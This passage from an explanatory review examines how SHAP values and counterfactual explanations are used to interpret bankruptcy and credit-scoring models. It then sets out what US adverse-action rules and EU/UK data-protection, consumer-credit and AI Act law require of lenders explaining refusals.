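| 3 | 188 | AUC 0.914: EBITDA, current assets, sales growth | AUC 0.957: company size, EBITDA, Korean trade growth |
| 5 | 303 | AUC 0.889: EBITDA, current assets, equity to assets | AUC 0.927: company size, LIBOR, type of operator |

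Kwon and colleagues conclude that a firm's own cash position decides whether it fails within a year, while market conditions matter more over longer periods. Their tables only partly support this plausible conclusion. Global trade growth ranks first even at one year. They write in the abstract that long declines in freight rates dominate at longer horizons, but no freight-rate index is in the top ten at any horizon. In the text, they also report one-year AUCs of about 0.90 to 0.92 for the best models using financial data alone, but the figure in the results table is 0.807.

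It is also odd that the models predict better three years ahead than one. Having more failures to learn from probably helps. Repeated records from the same firms may also contribute. The numbers of failing records are close to one, three and five times 62, which suggests that each longer horizon adds earlier years for roughly the same failed firms. The study describes ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which can put one year of a firm's data in the training set and another in the test set. A model could then identify a failing firm by features that hardly change, such as its size and the type of ships it operates. Those two variables rank first and third at five years.

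If that is what happened, SHAP values correctly show that the model relies on size and operator type, but neither variable would predict as well for firms outside the training data. Keeping all of a firm's records in the same fold would test this. Trade growth and LIBOR need a different test because they are the same for every firm in a given year, and the model may use them to identify bad years. Testing on years later than the training data would show whether they still improve predictions.

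### Agreement with theory

Researchers often argue that a model must be sound because SHAP ranks the ratios of classical bankruptcy theory highly. Ampomah and colleagues make this argument about 6,819 Taiwanese company records from 1999 to 2009, of which 220 were bankruptcies. They reduced 95 candidate variables to 23 and explained two of their best models:

| Model | AUC | Leading variables by SHAP |
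|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.941 | Retained earnings to assets, return on assets, net worth to assets, debt ratio |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.943 | Debt ratio, return on assets, asset turnover, persistent earnings per share, operating expense rate |

The paper doesn't state how much time passed between the accounts and the bankruptcies. It concludes that agreement with theory and earlier SHAP studies increases confidence that the models capture "economically plausible signals rather than spurious statistical artifacts".

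This agreement with the theory is weak evidence because almost any ranking of the variables would have produced it. Of the 23 variables, roughly 11 measure profitability, 4 measure leverage or solvency, and most of the rest measure efficiency or cash flow. Four variables drawn at random would include at least one measure of profitability and one of leverage about half the time.

The standard for agreement is also loose. The two models rank different ratios first and share only two leading variables, yet the paper treats both as confirming the theory. It cites the study by Nguyen and colleagues as further support, although the tax ratio and debtor days are not among Altman's five ratios. In the gradient boosting list, net worth to assets and the debt ratio contain nearly the same information.

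Even if a new model's importance rankings closely agreed with the classical ratios, that would be little evidence about what causes bankruptcy. Altman chose those ratios for how well they separated bankrupt firms from survivors, so a new model that ranks them highly mostly confirms, on new data, that they predict bankruptcy. That is useful, but it doesn't show that raising a firm's retained earnings ratio would keep it from failing.

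Disagreement with theory is more informative than agreement. If SHAP ranked a firm's registration number first, the developers would know to look for an error. A model whose rankings agree with theory can still have wrong interactions or rely on data that would not be available at the time of the forecast. Kwon and colleagues count the importance of liquidity at one year as validation of their model, but testing it on later years and on firms outside the training data would be much stronger evidence.

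### What a causal claim needs

The most direct evidence of what causes failure comes from an intervention. To find out whether late filing causes failure, a bank could offer accounting help to a random half of its business customers and compare failure rates a few years later. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including how many lost their main customer. Researchers cannot randomly assign debt to firms, but a lender can vary some terms, such as credit limits or payment dates.

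In a natural experiment, a rule or an accident does something similar. According to Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues, unlisted Italian companies can file simpler accounts unless they exceed two of three limits: €4.4 million in assets, €8.8 million in revenue and 50 employees. A researcher could compare the failure rates of firms just above and just below the limits. If the firms are otherwise alike, any difference is probably due to the fuller accounts. The comparison would not work if struggling firms stayed below the limits to avoid disclosure.

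Without either, a researcher has to assume a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the example of the lost customer, arrows run from losing the customer to both late filing and failure. Given this graph, the researcher should compare late and punctual filers separately among firms that lost a customer and firms that did not. Neither comparison shows a difference in failure, so late filing has no effect. This works only if the researcher has data on lost customers and has drawn the arrows correctly.

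Causal Shapley values build such a graph into the attribution. When the method sets one variable to the firm's value, it also lets that variable's effects change as the graph implies. A related version, asymmetric Shapley values, averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. For a firm that lost its main customer and filed late, the model that sees only late filing gives a PD 6.7 percentage points above average. The methods divide this gap as follows:

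| Method | Lost customer | Late filing |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | 6.7 |
| Causal Shapley values | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Causal Shapley values, if the analyst assumes that late filing causes the loss of the customer | 0 | 6.7 |

The results depend on whether the analyst assumes that losing customers causes late filing or the reverse, and data on these three variables fit both assumptions equally well. The analyst has to know from other sources that firms lose customers before they file late.

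Late filing also gets a positive value in every row, although it has no effect on failure, because all these methods explain the model's prediction and this model responds to late filing. If the model also had the lost customer as an input and fitted the data perfectly, its PD would be 20% or 2% whether or not the firm filed late, and late filing would get a value of zero. Causal Shapley values can therefore describe causes of failure only if the model has the causal effects right, which good predictions do not guarantee.

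### Treating a SHAP plot as advice

Several of these studies nevertheless offer their explanations as guidance. Carmona and colleagues tell managers to track the leading ratios and suggest this could prevent failure. *Ethical Transparency in Business Failure Prediction* (Romero Martínez, Pozuelo Campillo and Carmona Ibáñez) presents its XGBoost model of 3,806 Spanish firms as a tool for helping companies avoid financial trouble. Kwon and colleagues say SHAP supports targeted interventions, such as restructuring expensive debt.

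Some of this advice is sensible. A firm that cannot pay its short-term debts has good reason to restructure them, but that reason comes from knowing how firms run out of cash, not from a SHAP plot. The plot can draw a manager's attention to an unusually low current ratio, for example, but the manager then has to find out why it is low, because slow-paying customers and falling sales need different remedies. A manager cannot control LIBOR or world trade, and can only prepare for changes in them.

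A refused borrower who wants to be approved needs to know which inputs the model uses, whether or not they cause default. The lender can find out by running the model on a changed application, as counterfactual explanations do. This information may not help the borrower avoid default, because the model may not include the causes of default.

Getting approved and becoming less likely to default can require different actions. Suppose a borrower pays off a credit card with a personal loan of the same size and interest rate. Card utilisation falls to zero, and the model may now approve the application, but the borrower owes as much as before. If many borrowers did this, low utilisation would become a weaker sign that a borrower will repay, and the lender's model would underestimate these borrowers' risk until the lender retrained it.

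## Principal reasons for denial under US law

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its main reasons or tell them they have a right to ask for them. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Shanklin and colleagues trace it to the act's 1976 amendments. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. The reasons also let applicants catch mistakes in their credit files and see where they fell short.

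Lenders increasingly use SHAP to choose the reasons they give for denying credit. The law requires them to state the "principal reasons" but gives no formula for finding them, so showing that a SHAP-based list qualifies takes some argument.

### What the notice must contain

Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender takes "adverse action" when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or turns down a request for a higher limit, and it must then send an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, quotes the Act's requirement that a statement of reasons contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken" in its advisory opinion *Revocations or Unfavorable Changes to the Terms of Existing Credit Arrangements* (2022).

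The official commentary on notices, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds more detail:

- Accuracy: the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- Scored factors: if a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender may name only factors in the score, and it may not leave out any that was a principal reason. It must name the age of the applicant's car, for example, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.
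- Number: there is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- Detail: the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- Automatic rules: if a flat rule caused the refusal, such as one against past bankruptcies, the lender must name that factor.
- Mixed systems: if an applicant passes the score but a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses, they must come from both.

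The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender to disclose that it relied on a credit report or other outside information. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. Neither disclosure replaces the reasons for refusal. A lender that refuses someone because of delinquent debts in their credit report must give those debts as the reason, not just cite the report.

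The rules also cover businesses, but differ by revenue. The lender may rely on the applicant's statement of its revenue, and a sole proprietor's revenue counts as that of the business. The rules for small firms also apply to start-ups. For larger firms and for trade credit, such as a supplier financing its customer's purchases, the lender can give its decision orally or in writing within a reasonable time, and 30 days always counts as reasonable. A lender can avoid the distinction by following the consumer rules for everyone. The Act does not cover factoring, in which a firm sells its unpaid invoices.

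### Two example methods

The commentary describes two methods for choosing reasons from a score and allows any other method that produces "substantially similar" results. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. One uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing score, and the other the average among all applicants.

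An additive scorecard shows how they work. Suppose the small credit model had no interaction, and the log-odds of default were s = −3 + 1.5d + u + h. As in the permutation example, 30% of applicants have high utilisation, 10% have a short history and 20% have a recent delinquency, independently of one another. The cut-off stays the same, and so does the refused applicant, who has all three risk factors. Higher log-odds mean a higher risk of default, so we look for the factors on which the applicant is furthest above average.

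| | Utilisation | History | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's log-odds from this factor | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average among all applicants | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gap to all applicants | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Average among approved applicants nearest the cut-off | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gap to those applicants | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Delinquency is the main reason for denial when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but it isn't a reason at all when the comparison is with people who only just passed, because they all have a recent delinquency too. The commentary allows either answer, so a lender has a lot of discretion even with a scorecard that anyone can read. Some of the arbitrariness that critics find in SHAP therefore existed before SHAP did.

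### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB confirmed that lenders must give applicants accurate reasons in their notices, however complex their algorithms are. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the sample notice forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, including the 2022 advisory opinion on existing borrowers (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

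As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the withdrawals did not change the Act or the official commentary. A lender still can't excuse a vague notice by saying that its model is too complicated, because the commentary's accuracy rule makes no exception for that. But the withdrawals did remove the bureau's plainest statement of this point.

On April 22, 2026, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under this test, a lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise these "disparate-impact" claims. The new rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected trait. Shanklin and colleagues note that notices mainly deter this kind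 of direct discrimination, so the original argument for them still applies.

Two nonprofits and two consultancies that work on fair lending sued over the rule on May 27, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They did not ask the court to suspend it while the case proceeds. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the rule took effect on July 21 and that the briefing schedule runs into January 2027.

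State law can be stricter than federal law. Leung (2026) lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact, so lenders there have to check whether a variable disadvantages a protected group as well as whether their notices are accurate.

Another rule, dated May 1, 2026, removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must collect and report on small-business loans. Businesses that are denied credit still have a right to know why, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether the reasons given are plausible.

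### From SHAP values to reason codes

A notice lists reason codes rather than raw model variables. These codes are standard phrases, such as "recent delinquency", and each can stand for many variables. FinRegLab describes how lenders translate variables into reason codes.

Lenders first choose a tool that suits the model, typically the interventional version of TreeSHAP for XGBoost and Integrated Gradients for neural networks. Some lenders once used surrogate models, but FinRegLab warns that these are too inaccurate for notices. Lenders then choose a reference. Many SHAP programs use a random sample of the development data by default, and many lenders replace it with approved applicants. Others use all applicants, or the best score anyone could get on each factor, which has the advantage of not changing when the lender moves its cut-off.

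Next, the lender assigns each variable to a reason code and adds up the SHAP values for each code. In FinRegLab's example, four variables count delinquencies on bank cards and retail cards over the last 30 and 90 days, with SHAP values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. Two measures of utilisation have values of 0.1 each, as do unsecured debt and a recent bankruptcy. If the lender took the four largest values, all four reasons would be about card delinquencies. After grouping, the notice lists card delinquencies (0.7), utilisation (0.2), unsecured balances (0.1) and bankruptcy (0.1).

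The choice of groups can also affect which reasons a notice omits. If the same lender used separate codes for bank cards and retail cards, it would have five reasons, with values of 0.35, 0.35, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the notice listed only four, the lender would have to omit either the unsecured balances or the bankruptcy. FinRegLab says that correlation alone does not justify grouping two variables, and that careless grouping can hide how the model works.

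FinRegLab justifies the adding-up step by saying that Shapley values keep their meaning when summed. This is true for an additive score, but Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the value of a group generally differs from the sum of its members' values. In the earlier example, a lender refuses only people with high utilisation, a high balance and a short history. Each of the three has a value of 1/3, so a code that combines utilisation and balance gets 2/3, twice as much as history. If the lender switches utilisation and balance together as a single factor, that factor and history get 1/2 each. Adding up can therefore favour reason codes that contain more variables when variables interact.

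Nair and colleagues, whose employer Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for their method, switch correlated variables together. One of their simulated applicants had a 29.4% probability of default, above the 25% cut-off. When the variables were treated separately, credit age accounted for 59.5% of the gap in log-odds between this applicant and the reference, inquiries in the past 12 months for 31.2%, and card inquiries in the past 24 months for 5.7%. When the two inquiry variables were grouped, credit age accounted for 59.4% and inquiries for 36.2%, and Nair and colleagues would give the applicant only those two reasons. Adding the separate values for inquiries gives almost the same result here, 36.9%.

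Before using the codes, lenders can test them by substitution. FinRegLab suggests replacing the refused applicant's values for all the variables behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant, then rerunning the model. The PD should fall, and the reason should drop down the list. Lenders can run the same test on reasons left off the notice, to check whether changing the variables behind them would have improved the score more than changing those behind the listed reasons.

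An applicant learns nothing from a reason such as "Score component PQR below threshold", and little more from four separate lines about one delinquency from two weeks ago. The sample reasons in Regulation B are decades old, few and general. Some lenders have asked the CFPB for more examples, while others worry that a longer official list would discourage the use of new kinds of data. FinRegLab warns against choosing the closest sample reason if it doesn't describe the real reason for the denial.

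### Does SHAP name the factors actually scored?

The argument that SHAP complies with the law has four premises:

1. SHAP describes the factors that the model scored.
2. It measures each factor's share of the gap between the applicant and a reference.
3. The resulting list is substantially similar to what the commentary's example methods would produce.
4. The factors with the largest shares are the principal reasons.

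The claim about scored factors is largely right for interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP can attribute part of a prediction to a variable the model never uses, so a lender that listed that variable on a denial notice would be naming a factor it had not scored.

Even interventional SHAP explains only the output it is applied to, so SHAP values for the probability of default (PD) do not explain a denial caused by a fixed rule or a loan officer's decision.

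The reason code can also be wrong when the SHAP value is right. According to FinRegLab, models often learn that both very low and very high credit use are signs of risk. For an applicant with low use, utilisation may have a large SHAP value, but "credit utilisation too high" would be false. The lender could write just "credit utilisation", since the commentary doesn't require a direction. This would be accurate, but the applicant would probably assume that their utilisation was too high.

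### Which gap?

SHAP values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. Sudjianto and Burakov caution that this shows only that the values account for the whole difference, not that the lender chose a suitable reference.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant and shows where they fell short, so the natural comparison is with people who just qualified. One of the commentary's example methods makes this comparison. The reference in Nair and colleagues' example has a PD of 1.6%, far from the 25% cut-off. The argument for a nearby reference is persuasive as good practice, but the law does not require one, because the commentary's other example method uses all applicants.

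Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation shows how odd the result can be. The delinquent applicant from an earlier section was using 53% of their credit limit and had an account more than 24 years old. When this person was compared with random applicants who had only just passed, only delinquency and file age (0.40) counted against them. A notice based on these values would cite the length of the applicant's credit history, and almost anyone would take that to mean it was too short. The value is correct because, in the simulated default formula, a younger file lowers the risk when utilisation is high. When the reference applicants were more similar to this person, the value for file age was zero.

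Lenders that monitor only the overall mix of denial reasons may not notice how much individual applicants' reasons depend on the reference. When Sudjianto and Burakov switched to similar references, many of the changes in applicants' top reasons cancelled out in the overall mix. Delinquency's share of top reasons fell from 57% to 51%, and revolving credit's rose from 26% to 33%.

### When SHAP matches the example methods

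For an additive score, SHAP and the example methods give identical results if they use the same comparison group. Let the score be

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

where gₖ is the score for factor k. Switching factor k from a reference applicant r to the refused applicant x changes the total by gₖ(xₖ) − gₖ(rₖ), whatever the order. This is therefore the factor's SHAP value. Averaging over all applicants as references gives

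gₖ(xₖ) − average of gₖ

which is the gap between the applicant's score on that factor and the average score of all applicants. The second example method ranks factors by exactly this gap. If the references are applicants at or slightly above the passing score, SHAP matches the first example method instead. In the additive scorecard above, SHAP would reproduce both rows of gaps.

The lender has to average the contributions of real applicants rather than use the contribution of one applicant with average characteristics. Suppose utilisation u adds 2u² to the log-odds, and half of applicants use none of their credit while half use all of it. The average contribution is 1, but an applicant with the average utilisation of 50% would get 0.5. An applicant at 100% gets 2, which is 1 above the average contribution but 1.5 above the average profile's. The two calculations agree if every gₖ is a straight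 line.

Interactions break the match because a factor no longer has a score of its own. In the original small model, with its joint term 2uh, the lender must decide what "the score for utilisation" means before it can apply the second example method. It could average over everyone's history, as partial dependence does, or use the applicant's own history. For the applicant with all three risk factors, the gaps to all applicants are:

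| How the lender scores each factor | Utilisation | History | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| With everyone's values for the other factors | 0.14 | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| With the applicant's own values for the other factors | 1.40 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| SHAP, with all applicants as the reference | 0.77 | 1.17 | 1.20 |

Delinquency ranks first by a wide margin in the top row and last in the middle row. The SHAP values are halfway between those in the two rows, as they always are when factors interact only in pairs and are independent in the reference group. All three calculations agree when the score is additive, so each is a fair extension of the example method, and the commentary has no rule for choosing among them.

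A lender can therefore defend SHAP as substantially similar to the example methods if its model is close to additive. If the model has strong interactions, nobody can say what the similar result would be. A sensible check is to calculate both of the other versions for a sample of refused applicants. If the same four reasons rank highest each time, the choice makes no practical difference. The commentary also says that "various methods" can comply, so failing to match the examples would not by itself make a method unlawful. The lender would then have to defend the reasons on their accuracy alone.

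### Are the largest shares the principal reasons?

With the all-clear applicant as the reference, SHAP ranks delinquency first for the refused applicant in the small model, ahead of utilisation and history. But if the applicant had no recent delinquency, their PD would still be 27% and the lender would still refuse them. If they had low utilisation instead, their PD would be 18% and the lender would approve them. A longer history would have the same effect.

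The order does little harm in this model, because a notice with room for four reasons would list all three factors. It matters more when the notice can't list every factor. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone, while delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 each to history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilisation figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A four-reason notice would have the same problem if the applicant had two more separate risk factors worth over 2 each.

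The objection rests more on the purposes of the notice than on the wording of the rules. Lenders don't have to tell applicants what to change, and they have to disclose some reasons that nobody can change soon, such as a past bankruptcy. "Principal reasons" could reasonably mean the factors with the largest share of responsibility for the gap. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that, for a notice of a given length, SHAP picks the list that does best on one test of faithfulness. This test resets many groups of factors to the reference's values and measures how closely the fall in the score tracks the share of the listed factors in each group. But the law doesn't establish this as the right test, and SHAP can leave two factors off the notice by dividing their joint effect between them.

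Shanklin and colleagues caution that ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone also fails. Suppose the small model added 2 to the log-odds if an applicant had high utilisation, a short history, or both. For an applicant with both, correcting only one would leave the log-odds unchanged, so each factor would get zero. The notice would then name only delinquency and omit the larger penalty. SHAP handles this case better because it assigns 1 to each of the two factors.

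A lender could handle both cases by treating the interacting pair as a single reason, such as "high card use or short credit history" in the last example. The pair would then get its full effect of 4 in Shanklin and colleagues' example and 2 in the last one, and would rank first in both. This is easy in a model with one interaction, but in an ensemble of hundreds of trees, almost every variable may interact with several others, and a lender that combined them all would give reasons too broad to count as specific. It could instead run FinRegLab's substitution test on the reasons left off the notice, and add any that would have lowered the applicant's risk more than the reasons listed. The commentary's figure of four reasons is advice, so a lender may add a fifth when the applicant needs it.

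## Meaningful information about credit decisions under EU and UK law

A refused borrower in the EU also has a right to an explanation, mainly under data protection law rather than credit law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any organisation that scores people by computer, including lenders and phone companies. It requires a lender to explain how it used the applicant's data, whereas US law requires the lender to state the principal reasons for a refusal.

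Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone and that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A lender may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The lender must then let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

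Article 15(1)(h) of the EU and UK GDPR gives anyone subject to a solely automated credit decision the right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same kind of information without being asked when they obtain the data.

### People and companies

The GDPR protects only human beings. A sole trader is legally the same person as the business, so a bank that scores the business is scoring a person. A limited company has no rights under the GDPR, so an Italian manufacturer organised as one can't use Article 15 to find out why a bank's model predicts that it will fail, although the US notice rules do cover companies. If the bank also scores a director who guarantees the company's loan, the director has data-protection rights over that personal score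 but not over the company's.

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a legal overview from 2025, notes that many scholars also doubted the right would be effective, since Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), both about credit scores, have resolved much of this uncertainty.

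### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks scores that estimate how likely consumers are to meet future payments. A bank refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the agency described its methods in broad terms but called the variables and their weights a trade secret. It added that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

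In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the score "plays a determining role" in whether the bank lends. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so this condition was met.

The Court mainly argued that a narrower reading would leave applicants without an explanation. If only the bank made a decision, the agency would owe them none, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The judgment also means that an agency whose scores count as decisions needs an exception under Article 22, which otherwise prohibits automated decisions.

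How far this reaches depends on how the lender uses the score. In FinRegLab's example, a lender rejects everyone below 600 and looks more closely at scores between 600 and 700. An applicant at 580 is rejected on the score alone, so the score is itself a decision. If a loan officer refuses an applicant at 650 after reading their bank statements, the score probably isn't a decision. The case is harder if an officer reviews every file but almost always follows the score. The facts in SCHUFA suggest that the score still falls under Article 22 in that case, but the Court set no percentage for how often the officer must follow it.

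### The procedure and principles actually applied

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

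A second court then had to decide what information the agency had to give CK. The expert it appointed said this should include the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose a year's worth of scores calculated under the same rule, so that CK could check the information.

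The CJEU, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), set a different standard. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand and in plain language. Several points in the judgment matter for black-box models:

- Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every computing step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.
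- A complicated model does not excuse a lender from explaining it.
- The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used.
- The explanation must cover how the system works and also the result it produced for this person.
- It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The Court left that assessment to the Austrian court.

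The fourth point probably rules out an approach that some national courts had accepted. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria had required only the weight of each factor across all cases. Those weights may not explain an individual decision, because income might carry half the weight in general while a poor credit history decides one application.

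The Court demanded this much because people can't use their right to contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. It treated checking the data as a separate matter, since the opening words of Article 15(1) already entitle people to see the personal data an organisation holds on them. A lender therefore can't satisfy both the right to an explanation and the right to see the data with one short list of reasons.

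The agency had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access if disclosure would reveal one. The CJEU held that a country can't impose such a blanket exclusion. An organisation that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person can see. Since the explanation need not include the full algorithm, many lenders should be able to give one without disclosing any secret.

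### Counterfactual explanations

The Court's suggestion about different data closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to an applicant's data would have changed the decision, such as "We would have approved you if your income had been €5,000 higher." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), partly to help people contest decisions under the GDPR.

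To find one, a program searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision. With x for the applicant's data and x′ for the altered data, it solves

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to the model approving x′

In the small credit model, either low utilisation or a longer history would have got the refused applicant approved. The two changes are the same size, so a lender that reports only one of them is choosing for the applicant which change to pursue.

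According to Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, counterfactual explanations take little computing, work with any model and don't require the lender to reveal how the model works. They are also easy to understand, since children start to reason counterfactually between the ages of about five and twelve.

One assumption that Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) is that a program can compare changes in different variables using only the training data. Suppose an applicant would be approved with utilisation 20 percentage points lower or with two more years of credit history. A common approach divides each change by how much the variable typically differs between borrowers. If that is 25 points for utilisation and eight years for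 history, the distances are 0.8 and 0.25, so the program recommends the longer history. But the applicant might be able to pay down the card this month, while the longer history would take two years.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that a change in the data may not correspond to anything a person can do. The program also has no data on the rest of the applicant's life, so someone told they need more time in their current job might turn down a better-paid one. The model must stay the same until the person reapplies, and a larger change in the same direction must not reverse an approval. Otherwise an extra €5,000 of income could bring approval while an extra €10,000 brings another refusal. Finally, the approach treats the outcome as a yes or no, although the approved loan might come with an interest rate that the applicant can't afford.

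Some of these assumptions matter less for explaining a past decision than for giving advice. "A longer history would have led to approval" can be true of the refusal even if it is useless as advice. The lender can also choose among many true statements, which is a problem for both explanation and advice.

### SHAP lists and counterfactuals against the Court's wording

The CJEU did not name any tool. The table compares the court's requirements with a plain-language list of the four variables that have the largest SHAP values, and with a single counterfactual.

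| Requirement | SHAP list | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure and principles actually applied | Partly: divides up the score, but omits the cut-off and any separate rules | Partly: gives one change that would reverse the decision |
| Which personal data the system used | Only the top four variables | Only the variables in the stated change |
| Concise and intelligible | Yes | Yes |
| How different data would have changed the result | Not reliably | Yes, for the stated change |

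The SHAP list does worst in the last row because of interactions. In the small model, utilisation's SHAP value of 1 is half the effect of lowering utilisation. A reader who relied on that value would expect a PD of 38% with low utilisation and conclude that the lender would still have refused. The PD would actually be 18%, which is low enough for approval.

A counterfactual explanation can leave out factors that hurt the application. An applicant told only that low utilisation would have led to approval does not learn that the model also counted a recent delinquency against them. If that delinquency is someone else's, recorded on their file by mistake, they would not know to dispute it.

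The word "actually" also rules out some uses of these tools. A lender using conditional SHAP might cite a variable that the model ignores, which would not describe the procedure it applied. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" seems to have had a similar problem, since it didn't account for the result the phone company received. The CJEU said the agency would have to explain any such difference.

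A safer disclosure would combine the applicant's data and their sources, the score and the cut-off, the main factors in words, and a few changes that the lender has tested by rerunning the model. For the small model, the lender could state the principle that it refuses anyone with both high card utilisation and a short credit history. Neither a SHAP list nor a single counterfactual expresses that principle. For an ensemble of hundreds of trees, there may be no short statement that is true, in which case the lender has to rely on the combined disclosure.

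The guidelines that EU data protection authorities follow are less technical. As Górski reports, they recommend telling people which categories of data the organisation used and why it considers them relevant, how it built the profile (including any statistics), and how it used the profile in the decision. Much of this is the same for every applicant, so it can't replace an explanation of the individual result.

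### Consumer credit and the AI Act

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026 according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), adds a right specifically for borrowers. Under Article 18(8), a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision.

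"Involves" is a much lower threshold than "solely". The applicant with a score of 650 whom a loan officer refused may have no claim under Article 15(1)(h), but the directive covers them if the loan is ordinary consumer credit. It doesn't cover mortgages or business loans.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Models that score only companies are not in this category. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but just before then *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended *Article 113* of the Act and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring.

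Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As with the directive, it applies even if a human made the final decision.

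It isn't clear whether the right in Article 86 already applies. The article is not among the exceptions listed in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so the general date of August 2, 2026 covers it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them has been postponed. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027.

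Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. That seems correct for ordinary consumer loans but not for all credit. If a loan officer relies partly on a score to refuse a sole trader's business loan or a family's mortgage, the directive doesn't apply, and the GDPR right may not either. Article 86 could then be the applicant's only right to an explanation under these three laws.

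### Changes in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. UK lenders no longer need a contract, a specific law or the person's consent to justify a fully automated refusal. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

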